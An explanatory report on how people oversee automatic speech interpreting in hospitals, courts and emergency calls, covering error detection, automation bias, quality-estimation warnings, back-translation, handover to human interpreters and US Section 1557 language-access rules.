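People who notice that something is wrong in an automatically interpreted conversation may still blame the wrong party. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, by Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, reviews research in which people talking through machine translation attributed the machine's errors to the other person. A judge may decide that a witness is being evasive, which is worse than not noticing the problem. A doctor who hears a muddled answer may write "confused" in the patient's notes.

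Practice might help people oversee automatic interpreting. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 45 people French recordings with machine translations in written English. For each sentence, participants chose between the machine's translation and a professional one, which is roughly the decision a doctor makes about when to call an interpreter. Software then tried to answer a question using the resulting passage. If it succeeded, participants earned up to 12 points, minus a deduction for each professional sentence. If it failed because they had left a critical error in place, they lost six points.

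Over 16 passages, people with fluent or intermediate French got better at choosing which sentences to replace. Those with basic French did not, and tended to request more professional sentences as a precaution. Even so, the basic group averaged 38.5 points, while accepting every sentence would have scored about −6 and replacing every sentence would have scored zero. Participants learned most readily from incomplete or unnatural English, and had the most trouble with errors that depended on the subject of the passage.

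Errors are harder to notice in practice than in this study, where participants knew that their job was to find them and 11 of the 16 passages contained one serious enough to produce a wrong answer. A doctor is thinking about the diagnosis and may go through many correct sentences before a wrong one.

### The patient, witness or applicant

Only the patient knows what she meant, but she usually can't tell what the doctor heard. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 English speakers recorded requests, about half of them medical, and one of four systems translated each into written Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker answered questions about the translation, and a bilingual checker marked the answers and scored the translation. The English speakers, who knew no Portuguese, rated their satisfaction, their trust in the translation and whether they would use it in real life, both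 before and after learning the results from the Portuguese speaker and the checker.

| Speakers | Average rating before (out of 5) | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 4.06 | 3.87 |
| Black Americans | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| Hindi speakers using English | 3.76 | 3.35 |

All three groups had been too optimistic, though their average ratings fell only modestly after the feedback. The Hindi speakers' ratings fell the most, with good reason, because the checkers scored their translations lowest. Among men, for instance, the estimated average score was 62.7 out of 100 for Hindi speakers and 76.4 for white Americans. Yet before the feedback, Hindi speakers had rated their translations slightly higher than Black Americans rated theirs. The people who got the worst translations couldn't tell that from their own side of the conversation. Participants read prepared texts aloud in quiet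 surroundings, so a frightened patient would probably get worse translations than they did.

A doctor can get some of the same feedback without software. He can ask the patient to show with her fingers how many tablets she will take and point to the times on a clock, instead of asking "Do you understand?" This works quite well for checking a dose, but not for checking an account of how she feels.

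The patient can also do little if she suspects a mistake, since she may have to object through the same machine. She may not know that she is allowed to ask for an interpreter, and someone in custody or applying for asylum may fear that complaining will count against them. A card in her own language that says "Stop, I want a human interpreter" would let her object without using the machine, if staff have promised to act on it.

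### Bilingual staff

A nurse who speaks some Polish can catch mistakes that the doctor can't. She isn't acting as an ad hoc interpreter if the machine still translates and she only speaks up when something sounds wrong. But in Xiao and colleagues' study, visitors who knew some Spanish missed the errors in meaning, which are the dangerous ones. The nurse's limited Polish could also reassure the doctor more than it should.

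Difficult content makes checking harder still. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people original texts alongside translations, some of which were easy to read but had lost content, while others kept more of it. Participants rated the more faithful versions higher for simple stories, but their ratings showed no reliable difference for complex literary and philosophical prose. They gave only an overall rating, and might have done better if asked to look for omissions. Still, a nurse who can chat in Polish about the weather may not follow a surgeon's explanation of bile duct injury closely enough to notice that the machine has left out a risk.

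Hospitals can reduce this problem by testing staff in the language and on the subjects they will check. Hospitals also need to free these staff from other work while they listen, because a nurse who is setting up a drip will miss part of the conversation. Staff also need to know that they may interrupt someone more senior and that the person will stop, for example when a porter hears a surgeon's app make a mistake.

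### The monitoring interpreter

A monitoring interpreter is a qualified interpreter who listens to the machine's output and steps in when it is wrong. During the conversation, she can tell better than any other overseer whether the output is right, but acting on that knowledge is difficult.

In consecutive mode, the patient speaks for perhaps 15 seconds, and the monitor has to understand and remember all of it, just as she would if she were interpreting. She does not have to speak the English version herself, but when the machine does, she has to compare each part of it with what she remembers. If something differs, she has to decide whether it matters and, if it does, interrupt before the doctor acts on it.

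In simultaneous mode, the machine is still translating one sentence when the speaker starts the next, so the monitor has to follow two voices at different points in the speech. A human simultaneous interpreter also listens while she speaks, but she knows what she is about to say, whereas the monitor can't predict the machine's wording. If the monitor stops to correct one sentence, she may miss the next, so she needs a control that pauses the machine and a signal that makes the speaker wait.

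Working out her own version before hearing the machine's would help the overseer. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who see a system's output first tend to let it influence their judgment of the case. But an interpreter who already has a good English sentence in mind could say it herself, without the machine.

Whether monitoring saves money or interpreters' time depends on how many conversations each interpreter covers. If an interpreter listens to one conversation from beginning to end, the hospital pays for both the interpreter and the machine. The combination might be more accurate than either alone, but it doesn't free the interpreter to help anyone else.

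In the previous section's model, an interpreter working normally leaves about 0.24 serious errors uncaught in a conversation with ten consequential segments. An app that errs in a third of segments makes 3.33. If the interpreter monitors the app instead and catches 90% of its errors, 0.33 remain, slightly more than if she had done the interpreting, and she has to step in about once every three segments.

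Now suppose that she divides her time equally among three conversations. She hears a third of each and so catches about 30% of the errors. If *p* is the machine's error rate per segment, and the speakers themselves catch nothing, she leaves no more errors in each conversation than she would by interpreting it when

10 × p × (1 − 0.3) ≤ 0.24, or p ≤ 3.4%

With nobody monitoring, the machine would match her once 10 × p fell to 0.24, at an error rate of 2.4%. On these assumptions, a monitor shared among three conversations makes the difference only in the narrow range between 2.4% and 3.4%. The 90% is a guess, and the sum leaves out the two patients who would otherwise be waiting for her. Counting them would favour sharing, as would warnings that directed her to the doubtful sentences. A point against sharing is that when she switches to a conversation halfway through, she doesn't know what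 "it" refers to.

A more accurate machine also makes the overseer's job duller. If 2% of segments contained a serious error, she would hear about one every five conversations. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links an overseer's self-control to having a stimulating task and some autonomy. Listening to mostly correct sentences for a whole shift offers little of either.

It may therefore be best to use interpreters as monitors only temporarily. A hospital could have them monitor every conversation for the first few weeks with a new system, count the errors in each language, and then decide which conversations are safe without monitoring. After that, interpreters would do more good by interpreting consent conversations and being on call for the rest than by monitoring.

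### A later reviewer of recordings

A reviewer can replay a sentence, consult a dictionary and ask a colleague, so she can find errors that a monitor would miss. *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance* (Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska, 2026) shows what careful review involves. Two evaluators marked omissions, additions and substitutions in transcripts of interpreters working from English into Polish. Both had some interpreter training and received six more hours for this task. On a sample of 100 sentences, the first evaluator found 90% of the errors that the second had marked, and 82% of the first evaluator's marks matched the second's. An experienced interpreter then helped them settle the differences.

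That is good agreement, but the method is slow. ChatGPT-4o was a much less consistent substitute. With detailed instructions, it found up to 85% of the omissions the evaluators had marked, but its accuracy fell as it worked through more transcripts, and at worst the overlap was below 10%. It occasionally found errors the evaluators had missed. The speeches came from human interpreters and covered everyday subjects such as hobbies, so reviewing a machine's medical output might give different results.

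Review helps the individual patient only if it happens before the harm. A reviewer who checks discharge instructions the same afternoon can phone a patient before she takes her evening tablet. Sampling recordings every month is too late for that, but it may show that the system keeps failing in Dinka, and the reviewer can then get the hospital to withdraw it for that language. In court, a recording may support an appeal if the court has kept the original speech, because a reviewer can't check the interpreting from an English transcript alone. Keeping recordings reduces confidentiality, which is another reason to tell people about them beforehand.

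### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. People fail to act because the machine has given no alert, or they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. With automatic interpreting, the first form would be a doctor who assumes that all is well because the app has kept translating without an alert. The second would be a doctor who believes the app's "no allergies" although the patient's notes list a penicillin allergy.

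Expertise and training don't reliably prevent automation bias. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. He also describes police in London who judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Those officers could compare the two faces themselves, but a person who speaks only one of the languages can't check an interpretation against the original.

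Reliable systems make the problem worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system nearly always works, and that people become careless after a while without bad consequences. A synthetic voice may add to the problem. Fantinuoli cites research on human interpreters showing that pace, pauses and intonation affect how accurate listeners think the interpretation is, whatever its content. Developers who make the voice more pleasant could therefore make errors harder to notice.

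Automation bias may not be the whole explanation, however. Xiao and colleagues conclude that visitors who didn't know Spanish relied on poor translations mainly because they couldn't evaluate them and had nothing else to go on, rather than because they believed them. The evidence is suggestive at best, since it rests partly on visitors choosing from three descriptions of their own strategy. But if they are right, a poster telling nurses not to trust the app will achieve little, because a nurse who already distrusts it still needs the phone number of an interpreter who will answer.

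The same study gives reason to doubt that staff will learn from experience. Visitors became slightly less willing to use the translator again after clumsy sentences, or after errors that led them to choose wrongly. Mistranslations that didn't affect their choice put them off less. The researchers told everyone after each choice whether it was correct, whereas a doctor who acts on an undetected error may never find out.

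### Oversight that exists only on paper

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can oversee the algorithms, but most of the evidence suggests that people can't do so reliably. The policies also look like a safeguard, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system and then blame the staff who operate it.

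The second flaw could arise in a hospital whose policy requires staff to verify the accuracy of every machine translation. A night-shift nurse who doesn't speak Polish can't do this, but she uses the app with a Polish-speaking patient because nothing else is available. If the patient then takes the wrong dose, the nurse has broken the policy, but the managers who bought the app and cut the interpreting contract have not.

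Green's evidence comes largely from algorithms that make predictions, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and only part of it applies to interpreting. He found that people who override such a system often replace its judgement with a poorer one. A doctor who stops an interpreting app can call an interpreter instead of guessing what the patient said, so a false alarm wastes time and money but seldom reduces accuracy. The finding that people fail to notice a system's errors applies more directly. The problem is probably worse in interpreting, because a judge who sees a risk score can at least read the case file, while a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language has no similar way to check the app.

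Sterz and colleagues describe the research on human oversight as mixed overall. Green mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Training that includes deliberate errors can make people better at spotting errors later.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and approved it. The useful part for a hospital is that it would have to find out whether its nurses can catch the app's errors before it relied on them to do so.

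### When imperfect oversight is worth having

Someone might reply to Green that imperfect oversight is still better than none. A doctor who speaks no Polish will still notice if the app goes silent, translates into Russian or produces nonsense such as "frozen devotees". Putting a named person in charge also makes someone accountable for what happens.

The first half of this reply is correct but incomplete. Han and colleagues' participants quickly learned to use incomplete and unnatural English as warning signs, but noticing a problem helps only if staff have a working alternative to the machine. The hospital also has to avoid treating the overseer as a reason to use the machine more widely. If a doctor catches 20% of serious errors and the hospital, reassured by this, doubles the number of similar conversations in which it uses the app, the number of uncaught serious errors rises by 60% (2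 × 0.8 = 1.6). A doctor who catches only obvious failures should still be able to stop the machine, but his oversight doesn't justify using the app to obtain consent.

Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, enough knowledge and self-control. A doctor can fairly be held responsible for choosing an interpreting app when a human interpreter was free, or for ignoring an answer that made no sense, but not for a fluent mistranslation that he had no means of detecting. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash, found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Naming someone as the overseer therefore doesn't ensure that they will feel able to prevent harm.

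People should be responsible for what they control. The managers who choose the system, the languages and the interpreting budget should answer for the errors that staff can't detect, and staff should answer for how they respond to the warnings they get. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers may hesitate to override a system if they have to file a report each time. A hospital that wants nurses to stop the machine should let them do so without explanation, and ask for a written reason when someone keeps using it in a consent conversation.

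The hospital can also test the arrangement. An actor plays a Polish-speaking patient, and a simulated app produces English with known errors, some absurd and some plausible. The hospital counts how many errors the doctor catches and times how long an interpreter takes to join. It will know which condition it has failed to meet if the doctor misses a wrong dose, or catches it and then spends 20 minutes on hold for an interpreter.

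## Error warnings, back-translation and handover to a human interpreter

Software can give a doctor who doesn't speak Polish some clues that a translation is wrong. It can score each translation and warn him about doubtful ones, or translate the Polish back into English so he can compare it with what he said. He can also check what the patient has understood, and call a human interpreter if he still has doubts.

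### How a score becomes a warning

Researchers use quality estimation to compare systems, but it can also run during a conversation. The software takes a recording or transcript of the patient's words and the machine's English translation, and produces a single score. The app warns the user when the score falls below a threshold the developer has set.

Suppose the patient says, "Nie mogę brać aspiryny" (I can't take aspirin), and the machine produces "I can take aspirin". The translation might score 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. With a threshold of 3, the app would mark the sentence as doubtful or hold it back. With a threshold of 2.5, the doctor would hear it without a warning. A higher threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct sentences.

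In 2024, Ropers and colleagues proposed warnings of this kind after provoking serious errors in Meta's speech translation models. They used BLASER 2.0, a model that rates how close two sentences are in meaning on a scale from 1 to 5. The original sentence can be speech or text. They recommended that apps warn users about any translation scoring below 3 or 3.5, depending on how many false alarms the developer would tolerate.

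The paper's examples show how hard it is to choose a threshold. One model translated "Checking your e-mail, Joe?" as "It's hard to believe, but it's true", which scored 3.10 on BLASER. From a recording without speech, it produced "I'm sorry, but I don't know what to do", which scored 3.50. A threshold of 3 would miss both errors, and a threshold of 3.5 would catch only the first. The two correct translations among the examples scored 4.25 and 4.59, so a higher threshold might have worked better. On this ordinary material, BLASER separated invented text from good translations almost perfectly.

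BLASER did worse on errors that testers had deliberately provoked. Given one good translation and one with a critical error, it scored the good one higher about 65% of the time when working from speech and 73% when working from a transcript. Guessing would give 50%. CometKiwi, a model that compares written texts, scored the good one higher 80% of the time. Neither model could distinguish critical errors from minor ones. Ropers and colleagues suggest this is because the harm depends partly on what people do with the translation, which the scores do not measure.

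In a cascade system, scoring the translation against the transcript also misses speech recognition errors. If the recogniser gets a dose wrong, the English will match the faulty transcript and score highly even though the dose is wrong. The software can avoid this by checking the English against the recording, or against a transcript from a different recogniser that may not make the same mistake.

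### What current scores can and can't detect

Newer models take in the audio directly. In *HydraQE*, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) describe one they built on a speech recogniser and entered in a 2026 competition for scoring translations of English speech into German and Chinese. It beat BLASER 2.0 and slightly outperformed CometKiwi, even though CometKiwi had correct transcripts. They could not test BLASER 3.0, the successor described in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), because it was not publicly available.

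HydraQE ranked whole systems very well, scoring 96 out of 100 for agreement with human judges. On single sentences, its correlation with the judges was only 0.29. Ignoring ties, this means it agrees with them about which of two translations is better roughly 65% of the time. A hospital could therefore use quality estimation to help choose a product, but has much less reason to trust its rating of a single sentence translated during a consultation.

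The training data may make small but dangerous errors, such as "take" instead of "don't take" in a clinic, particularly hard to detect. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier trained their model partly on translations they had damaged on purpose, for example by removing a sentence or replacing about half the words. They made few examples with small changes, because changing one or two words may reverse the meaning or hardly affect it, and software can't easily assign the right score.

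Error warnings can also miss mistakes in tone. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that score translations gave lower scores when a translation got the speaker's gender wrong or didn't fit the way a sentence was spoken. Models with access to the audio performed at or below chance. The researchers trained new models, which also failed to detect these errors reliably. The researchers found that the models tended to score the translation without using the recording, and that the training data contained too few relevant examples. A doctor therefore can't count on a warning when a patient says "two tablets" doubtfully and the translation sounds certain.

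Züfle and colleagues also found that CometKiwi's correlation with human ratings fell from about 0.35 with correct transcripts to 0.29 with automatic ones, in which roughly a quarter of the words were wrong. Noise in a clinic can therefore make the translation worse and also make the score less reliable at detecting the errors.

The right threshold may also depend on the language. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026), which uses quality estimation to filter translated texts, sets a separate threshold for each direction of translation. Ropers and colleagues found that BLASER's scores were spread similarly across ten widely spoken languages, so a single threshold might work for those, but a hospital shouldn't assume that it would also work for a less widely spoken language such as Dinka.

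### Why better systems can make warnings less useful

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Let *p* be the share of utterances that are seriously wrong, *s* the share of those errors that the detector catches, and *f* the share of good utterances that it wrongly flags. Then

share of warnings that are true = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose the detector catches 80% of serious errors and wrongly flags 10% of good utterances. These figures are illustrative and probably more favourable than BLASER's results justify. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 utterances.

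| Utterances that are wrong | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true | Errors without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |
| 2 in 100 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 |

With the worse system, a conversation of 40 utterances triggers about seven warnings, three of them correct. With the better system it triggers four or five, and on average fewer than one is correct. A doctor who has often asked patients to repeat themselves for no reason will probably stop asking.

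If he stops heeding the warnings, the hospital's patients are no safer with the better system, even though it makes a fifth as many errors. It makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 utterances, and all 20 get past him. The worse system made 100, but the detector caught 80 of them, so 20 also got past him when he heeded its warnings.

To keep 47% of warnings correct with the better system, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1.8%. The developer could instead warn only about the sentences that matter most. Quality estimation can't pick these out, but simpler software could look for numbers, drug names and negations. The warning should also give the doctor something to do, such as "Ask her again how many tablets", because a yellow triangle alone doesn't help him much.

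Feinberg and colleagues found clinically significant errors in a third of the passages Google Translate translated. At that rate, 80% of this detector's warnings would be correct, but a hospital with such a poor system needs a human interpreter more than better warnings.

### Back-translation

With back-translation, the doctor says a sentence in English, and the app translates it into Polish and then back into English. The doctor himself compares the result with what he said.

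Suppose someone using an interpreting app says, "Take one tablet every other day." The app translates this into Polish as "Proszę przyjmować jedną tabletkę codziennie", which means one tablet every day. The back-translation reads "Please take one tablet every day", so the user notices the error and tries again.

Then the doctor says, "Eventually you will need an operation." The app translates "eventually" as *ewentualnie*, a Polish word that looks similar but means "possibly" or "if need be". When translating back into English, it makes the same mistake in reverse and produces "eventually", which hides the first error. The two English sentences match, so the doctor is satisfied, but the patient thinks she may never need the operation.

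The app may also translate correctly into Polish but make a mistake translating it back. The doctor then sees an error that the patient never heard, and may replace a good translation with a worse one.

### What happened when people used these aids

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) compared quality estimation with back-translation. They showed 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions, each with Google Translate's Chinese version, to 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence in the decision.

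The doctors then went through the same sentences again with help. Thirty saw one of three labels from a quality estimation model called COMET-QE: the translation kept the meaning, kept most of it or kept only some of it. The other 35 saw a back-translation, also from Google.

COMET-QE's labels were fairly crude. On the model's scale from −1 to 1, the middle label covered only scores between 0.072 and 0.101, so a difference of 0.03 could separate the best label from the worst. Three bilingual doctors judged that nine of the translations carried a moderate to life-threatening risk. COMET-QE gave two of these the best label and only two the worst.

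Even so, the labels improved the doctors' decisions overall. Their score, which rewards confident correct decisions and penalises confident wrong ones, rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels. With back-translation, it rose only from 7.9 to 8.6, which was not a significant change.

Back-translation worked much better than labels for the dangerous sentences. One told a patient to start two antibiotics, with doses, and the Chinese translation was seriously wrong. Of the doctors who saw a back-translation, 94% correctly held the sentence back, compared with 53% of those who saw labels. For a sentence about surgeons draining a patient's knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

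The back-translation group was better at rejecting bad translations, while the label group was better at accepting good ones. The overall score does not show this difference because it treats wrongly accepting a translation and wrongly rejecting one as equally bad. In an emergency department, rejecting a good translation may mean waiting for an interpreter, but accepting a bad one may mean that the patient takes the wrong drug. The result therefore favours back-translation for high-stakes sentences. However, the doctors had less confidence in it, rating it 1.6 out of 5 for use in their work, compared with 2.6 for the labels.

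The doctors in the study were reading text, with no patient waiting for a reply. The researchers also told them to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, which may have made them more willing to hand over a doubtful translation. The sample of nine risky sentences is small. Both the translation system and COMET-QE have since been surpassed.

The doctors said they would like to see where the errors in a translation were. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested this idea and others. It asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of Covid-19 information were safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations needed correcting before they were shared. Participants answered once without help and again with one of four aids.

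| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Explanation written by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered from both versions | 76.5% | 7.8% |

Highlighting was the only aid that did not significantly improve accuracy, probably because the participants couldn't read the words it marked. In the most successful aid, software wrote questions about the English text and answered each one twice, first from the original and then from the back-translation. Any difference between the answers showed the participant which part to check. However, this aid's lead over back-translation was not statistically significant, and participants were generally still better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

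The design probably also made back-translation look better than it would in an app. Researchers planted the errors in human translations, and Google Translate then translated them back into English. An app usually uses the same system in both directions, so it may be more likely to repeat a confusion like *ewentualnie* when translating back, which would hide the error.

Also, only the speaker can check a back-translation, because the listener doesn't know what was originally said. When the patient talks, an app would have to show her a Polish version of its English translation, and she may be in too much pain to read it, or unable to read. In spoken conversation, the extra step would also make every turn longer, and LingualAI already took nearly ten seconds per message without it. A doctor could reasonably use back-translation only for doses, dates and instructions about when to seek help.

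Users should be cautious even when the back-translation matches the original sentence. Carpuat and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which back-translation made people more confident in their messages but did not improve the translations.

### Simple checks in conversation

Some checks need no extra software. The doctor can give one instruction at a time and wait for a response, which leaves the machine fewer chances to break a sentence in the wrong place. This also makes errors easier to trace, because if the patient looks puzzled after a single sentence, the doctor knows which one to rephrase.

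He can say important details in two ways. "Tuesday, the thirteenth of October" contains a check, because if the machine changes the number, the day and the date no longer match. For a dose, he can say "fifteen, one five" and write the digits on paper. Drug names are best written down too, or read from the box.

People who use machine translation often develop similar habits on their own. Carpuat and colleagues cite research in which users repeated information and varied their vocabulary less. These habits make communication less natural. That matters little when the subject is a dose, but a patient describing a miscarriage shouldn't have to do it in short, repetitive sentences.

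The most useful check is to ask the listener to repeat the message in her own words. The doctor might ask, "How will you take these tablets at home?" If the English reply is "One every day" and he prescribed something different, he knows something has gone wrong and he shouldn't send her home yet. He can't tell from the reply whether the machine mistranslated his instruction or her answer, or whether she misunderstood a correct Polish translation.

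This improves on automatic back-translation because it also tests whether she understood. It can still fail in the same way if she repeats the word *ewentualnie* and the machine again turns it into "eventually". It is safer to ask a question that avoids the original wording, such as "Is it certain that you will need an operation, or only possible?"

### When to bring in an interpreter

If these checks fail, the next step is a handover, which means switching from the machine to a human interpreter during the encounter. Quality estimation alone is a poor trigger for this. With the better system in the table, the detector flags 11.4% of all utterances. If the warnings are independent, calling an interpreter at the first warning would lead to a handover in about 99% of 40-utterance conversations. Calling one only after the patient had repeated the sentence and the detector had flagged it again,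 at the same rate, would still lead to a handover in about 41%.

A more practical rule would combine error warnings with what people notice. Staff could call a human interpreter when a second attempt at an important question fails, or when an answer contradicts the records. They should also call one when the conversation moves to a subject for which the hospital requires a human, or when anyone asks for one.

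ConveyConnect AI Interpreter, which Convey911 launched in June 2026 for emergency calls, lets the call taker decide when to start the machine, whether to continue with it and when to press a button for a live interpreter. The company says that the machine works best in routine, predictable conversations and that the button connects to a network of more than 70,000 interpreters. Its announcement includes no error rates or measured handover times, and it doesn't describe any way for the caller to start a handover.

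The call taker can press the button at any point, but she needs a reason to. Suppose a woman says in Polish, "Mąż zasłabł", which usually means that her husband has fainted or collapsed, and the call taker hears "My husband has got weaker". The English is fluent and plausible, so the call taker has no reason to suspect an error. A policy of using human interpreters by default for high-stakes calls doesn't help here, because the mistranslation makes the call sound less serious than it is. Staff can't reliably judge the stakes of a call if they depend on the machine's translation to understand it.

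A fixed set of short questions would help. If the call taker always asks "Is he awake?" and "Is he breathing normally?", a "no" should reveal the emergency even after a bad first translation. The call centre could also have her call a human interpreter as soon as she hears a foreign language, and use the machine only until the interpreter joins. Some interpreters would then join calls that didn't need them, which costs money, but the call taker wouldn't have to notice an error before bringing one in.

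The caller needs her own way to trigger the handover, because she may be the first to notice that the questions make no sense. At the start, the system could play a message that a professional translator prepared in advance: "A machine is translating this call. Press zero at any time for a human interpreter." Pressing a key doesn't depend on speech recognition, and it works for someone who has to whisper. In a clinic, the patient could press a large button on their side of the screen. In either case, the system should call the interpreter without first asking the doctor or call taker for approval.

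### What happens during the handover

Handover should be timed from the request until the interpreter conveys her first sentence. This includes finding someone who speaks the language, connecting her and explaining the situation. Convey911 criticises older services for keeping call takers on hold, but its own product also has a button for reaching human interpreters, so buyers should ask how long these interpreters take to join at three in the morning, in each language.

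Requesting an interpreter early makes a big difference. If telephone interpreters take two to ten minutes to connect, as 911Translate claims, and the call taker requests one three minutes into the call, the interpreter joins five to thirteen minutes in. Until then, the call taker can send an ambulance and keep asking short questions. In a clinic, the doctor can examine the patient while waiting but should put off anything that depends on a long explanation.

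When the interpreter joins, she needs a short briefing on what is urgent and which statement is in doubt. In the emergency call, the call handler could say, "The caller speaks Polish. A machine has been translating for three minutes. It translated her as saying her husband was weak, and I need to know whether he's conscious." The interpreter should also introduce herself to the caller, who may not realise that a person has replaced the machine.

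A transcript could help the interpreter catch up during a longer appointment. Singh and colleagues describe LingualAI, for example, which displays the original words next to the translation and keeps a history of the conversation. But the transcript may contain recognition errors, and reading it takes time. It also shows her everything the patient has said so far, some of which she may not need to know. It is usually better to let the patient repeat the important parts.

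The interpreter can't vouch for anything the machine translated before she arrived. If the machine gets 2% of utterances seriously wrong and has already translated 20, there is about a one in three chance that it has made at least one serious error. The doctor should therefore go back over anything he plans to act on, such as allergies, current drugs and what the patient has agreed to.

He should ask these questions again without suggesting an answer. "You have no allergies, is that right?" invites a tired patient to say yes, whereas "Has any medicine ever made you ill?" gives her a chance to mention the penicillin. If her answer differs from the machine's version, he should correct the notes, keep the earlier answer visible and mark it as a machine translation. He also has to tell anyone who may have acted on the earlier answer. On the emergency call, he has to tell the ambulance crew that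 the man they expect to find weak has collapsed.

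## What the rules require in United States health care

Federal rules limit American hospitals' discretion over when to call an interpreter. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination in health care on grounds that include national origin. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has written rules under it that protect patients who speak little English. The two most relevant to automatic interpreting are 45 CFR 92.201 (eCFR, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*) and 45 CFR 92.4 (eCFR, *Definitions*).

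### Who must offer an interpreter

The rules apply to health programs that receive federal money, to HHS itself, and to the insurance marketplaces and plans set up under the Act. The National Health Law Program (2024), an advocacy group, says they cover "virtually all entities operating in the health care system". In a hospital or a doctor's practice, the rules apply at the front desk as well as in the operating room. They also protect a patient's companions, such as a mother who speaks little English when her child, the patient, speaks it well.

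A hospital must take "reasonable steps to provide meaningful access" to each of these people. Its language help has to be free, accurate and timely, and protect the patient's privacy and ability to make her own decisions. When she needs spoken interpreting, the hospital "must offer a qualified interpreter". The rules don't require her to accept any language help.

HHS defines a qualified interpreter as someone who has "demonstrated proficiency" in both spoken languages, interprets "without changes, omissions, or additions" while preserving the speaker's tone and emotion, and follows accepted interpreting ethics, including confidentiality. The interpreter may work in person or remotely. The definition doesn't mention certification, so Feinberg's interpreters, who had taken a four-week course, might qualify. A bilingual nurse doesn't qualify merely by saying that she speaks good Polish. The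 HHS Office for Civil Rights warned hospitals about this in a December 2024 letter, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*.

The rules strictly limit when a hospital may use an ad hoc interpreter, such as a patient's adult son. It may rely on him in an emergency with an "imminent threat" to someone's safety or welfare if no qualified interpreter is immediately available, but a qualified interpreter must later confirm or supplement what he conveyed. Outside emergencies, he may interpret only if the patient requests it in private with a qualified interpreter present. The hospital must also document the request and judge whether relying on him is appropriate. A child may interpret only in an emergency.

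These restrictions mention adults, children and staff, but not machines. A nurse choosing between the patient's son and an app therefore has a clear rule only for the son.

### Applying rules for text to speech

Section 92.4 defines machine translation as automated translation that is "text-based" and instant, "sometimes with an option for audio input or output", and done without a qualified human translator's help or review. A cascade system fits this definition well, but a vendor could argue that an end-to-end system does not, because it has no written stage. That would be a strange result, since a nurse can't tell from the screen which design she is using. The argument would also help the vendor little, because the hospital would still have to offer a qualified interpreter.

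Under section 92.201, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three cases:

- the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of the patient
- "accuracy is essential"
- the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language"

Most of these terms describe written documents. The full wording refers to "underlying text" and "source documents or materials", and HHS defines a qualified translator by skill with written language, so a qualified translator may never have interpreted a conversation. Only the condition about accuracy applies easily to speech.

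National Law Review nevertheless interprets the provision as covering speech, with review by a qualified translator or interpreter. The regulation does not include the words "or interpreter", though they make sense because an interpreter is better placed to check a conversation. HHS has been less clear about whether the provision covers speech. Its letter associates the problem mainly with documents and omits the words about audio when it paraphrases the definition of machine translation. But its example of urgent use is an emergency medical technician communicating with a patient, presumably by talking.

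The regulation deals with interpreting and translation in separate paragraphs, so a stricter reading is possible. If live speech always counts as interpreting, a translator's review can't make the machine's output a substitute for a qualified interpreter. This reading is persuasive on the duty to offer an interpreter. But if the patient declines the interpreter and the nurse uses an app, the review requirement would not apply to the app's output, and the patient would lose a protection that National Law Review's reading gives her.

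### Whether a machine can be a "qualified interpreter"

HHS wrote "qualified human translator" in the review provision but left the word "human" out of its definition of a qualified interpreter. A vendor might argue that a machine can therefore meet that definition.

A machine probably doesn't meet the definition of a qualified interpreter. The definition describes "an interpreter who" has shown proficiency and adheres to professional ethics, and the letter paraphrases this as "someone who". HHS also defined machine translation separately, by the absence of a qualified human. National Law Review concludes that AI can assist a qualified human translator but can't functionally replace one where patients need meaningful access.

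Current systems would also struggle to preserve a speaker's tone, as the definition requires.

A hospital may still use machine interpreting as a supplement, because the regulation's list of language assistance services is open-ended and the duty to offer an interpreter applies only "when interpretation services are required". When HHS judges whether a hospital has done enough, it gives "substantial weight" to the nature and importance of the conversation. An app is therefore easier to justify when a patient wants another blanket than when she is deciding about surgery.

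### What review could mean once the words are spoken

A translator can correct a letter before the hospital sends it, but the patient hears a spoken sentence before anyone can object to it.

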